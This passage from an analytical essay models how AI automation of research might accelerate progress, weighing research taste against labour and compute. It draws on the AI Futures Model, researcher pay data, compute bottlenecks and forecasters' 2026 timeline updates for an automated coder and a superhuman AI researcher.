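where L is human labour, f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do half of them, each person can spend twice as long on each of the rest.

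Kwa chose cautious assumptions for the model, in which AI never automates every task and people have to do the remaining ones however fast AI does the others. Even so, the model's median date for 99 per cent automation is 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

Little of that increase comes directly from automation. At 99 per cent automation, the same staff can do 100 times as much work, but Kwa's values for α lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.35, so research output rises only 1.6 to 5 times. Most of the rest comes from growth in the quantity of compute, which Kwa assumes will increase 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

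The model does not show that taste is unimportant. Kwa regards everyday taste as an extension of programmers' planning, so when 99 per cent of research is automated, most everyday taste is too. The model leaves out superhuman taste. Kwa says that if such taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient, progress after automation could be faster than the model predicts.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to doubt that AI will acquire everyday taste along with coding ability. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a trend in taste measured on scored tasks, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's study, could make AI seem much closer to choosing a research programme than it is. But when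 Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, an older and a newer model lost similar shares of their compute multipliers, which is slight evidence against a widening gap.

### What researchers' pay can tell us

AI companies pay their star researchers more than ten times what most of their colleagues earn, and perhaps over a hundred times what a typical postdoc earns. If pay reflected taste, a ratio of 3.7 would be far too low.

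Epoch AI explains why large differences in pay may not reflect large differences in ability. The economist Sherwin Rosen showed that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several less able people can't replace that person. At the 2012 Olympics, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres by 0.12 seconds and received nearly all the attention. Pay also varies more among actors, who can reach millions of people at once, than among truck drivers, who can each drive only one truck. In American wage data, actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for their job, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

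AI research meets both conditions. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing. One researcher finds a way to cut that by 1 per cent, and another by 1.5 per cent. The second researcher is only one and a half times as good, but is worth an extra $50 million a year. A company would therefore gain less from copying its best researcher than the pay gap suggests, because the copies would have only a modest advantage in taste.

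Pay is also poor evidence that the gap in taste is small, since it is compatible with a ratio of either 2 or 20. Epoch AI points out that star researchers may also know the results of expensive experiments at other companies or manage large teams, and that nobody has a good measure of researcher quality.

### If compute is the limit

Most of the AI company researchers Forethought interviewed in 2024 expected a shortage of compute to limit how much extra labour could achieve. The AI Futures Model includes such a limit, so unlimited coding labour with no more compute would speed up research by only a finite factor. The forecasters' 90 per cent interval for that factor runs from 2 to 201, which is wide enough to include both a severe compute bottleneck and a mild one.

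The table gives throughput relative to today's, using the model's exponents and holding experiment compute fixed:

| Speed-up with unlimited coding labour | Throughput with 10 times the labour | Throughput with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 201 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

Even on the most optimistic assumption, 100 times as much coding labour only slightly more than triples the number of experiments. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks concerns increases in labour far larger than 100-fold.

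Taste avoids this limit because it multiplies the value of whatever experiments a company can run. A company may also be able to gain some taste by letting models think for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote numerical predictions before seeing results, listed criteria for stopping a run early, and searched more of the literature. Its compute multiplier rose 1.4-fold for 53 per cent more money, although the gain could have been luck.

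More thinking may not help indefinitely, because although a model doesn't need to run an experiment whose result it can predict, some results depend on chance. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each to estimate how much scores vary when nothing important has changed. On 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between guessing that the score would stay the same and making the best prediction this variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of the gap by about 2030.

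Running experiments in parallel has a different limit. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round, whereas a longer run gives a researcher more rounds of learning. Researchers also acquire taste by learning from results, so the two factors in the model are less separate than they appear in the formula. A company may develop better taste by running more experiments, but its old instincts may no longer help when it moves into a new area.

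### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The forecasters focus on two milestones. An automated coder is an AI system that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers without AI.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI systems were completing longer programming tasks. By August his median was November 2027, while Lifland and colleagues reported medians of January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Taste had little to do with these changes. Halstead wrote in August that the group was not tracking taste as an indicator for this milestone, although early results on it made him expect human-level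 coding somewhat sooner.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Under their model, the chance of this had been less than 4 per cent, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, which were the most aggressive. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo's forecast had previously been the earliest, and he had given only even odds of one arriving before 2029.

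They used several methods to estimate the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
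| Extrapolation of staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

Taste therefore played a part, but METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. The taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the full model, so the first two rows are not independent. In the median simulation that passed the filter, AI had matched the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The forecasters inferred that level from the speed of progress, because simulations with worse taste usually couldn't reach that speed in time.

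Filtering a model this way is risky when the model gave the observed result such a low probability. The surviving simulations have unusual parameters, which may be compensating for an error in the model's structure. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates became later, so the result depends on what one filters for. They looked for why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

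Cotra reached a similarly short forecast more simply, with a naive extrapolation that gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra's calculation of the roughly tenfold speed-up in labour behind METR's result has no separate term for taste. Cotra describes a tenfold speed-up as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside, rather than becoming a team of ten. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

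In Cotra's calculation, which has no separate term for taste, finding better methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. In the AI Futures Model, taste multiplies research effort directly, so a two- to threefold improvement in taste would produce the same speedup. That improvement is smaller than the model's gap between the median researcher and the best of a thousand. METR's estimate could therefore reflect a large increase in labour, a moderate improvement in taste, or some of each.

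### Three cases

The formulas allow a direct comparison of quantity and taste. Suppose again that S initially grows at a rate that would multiply it by five in a year, that β is 0.315, and that research effort changes once and then stays constant. For the cases with limited compute, suppose also that unlimited coding labour would speed up research 20-fold, which is about the middle of the forecasters' range on a logarithmic scale.

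| Case | Research effort | S after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 9 |
| Throughput up tenfold, taste fixed | 10 | 2,100 |
| Taste up from 1 to 3.7, throughput fixed | 3.7 | 140 |
| Coding labour up 100-fold, compute and taste fixed | 2.1 | 39 |
| Coding labour up 100-fold and taste up to 3.7, compute fixed | 7.9 | 1,100 |

When effort is constant, multiplying it by ten has the same effect as running the clock ten times as fast. The company in the second row makes 20 years of ordinary progress in two years.

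To match that through taste alone, a company would need researchers whose taste is 5.4 standard deviations above the median, a level about one person in 40 million reaches. If taste is limited to the human range, quantity has more room to grow. An AI system might exceed that range, but only if the model's formula still holds so far beyond it.

The second row is hard to achieve, however, because under the model's exponents a company would need about 50 times as much coding labour and 50 times as much experiment compute to run ten times as many experiments. AI can supply the labour quickly, but the compute depends on factories and power stations. The fourth row is closer to what a company could do within a year or two. In that row, 100 times as much labour achieves less than replacing median taste with the best human taste.

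Researchers could run more experiments on the same compute if each were smaller, but recognising which results will hold at full scale is part of taste.

The tenfold case also assumes the extra experiments are as good as the old ones. A company that used to test its best 100 ideas and now tests 1,000 will test many it used to reject, and copies of one AI model will propose some ideas more than once. If the average value of an experiment falls by half, research effort rises only fivefold. If it falls to a tenth, the company gains nothing from the extra 900 experiments. The AI Futures Model has no term for duplicated ideas and doesn't make taste fall as throughput rises.
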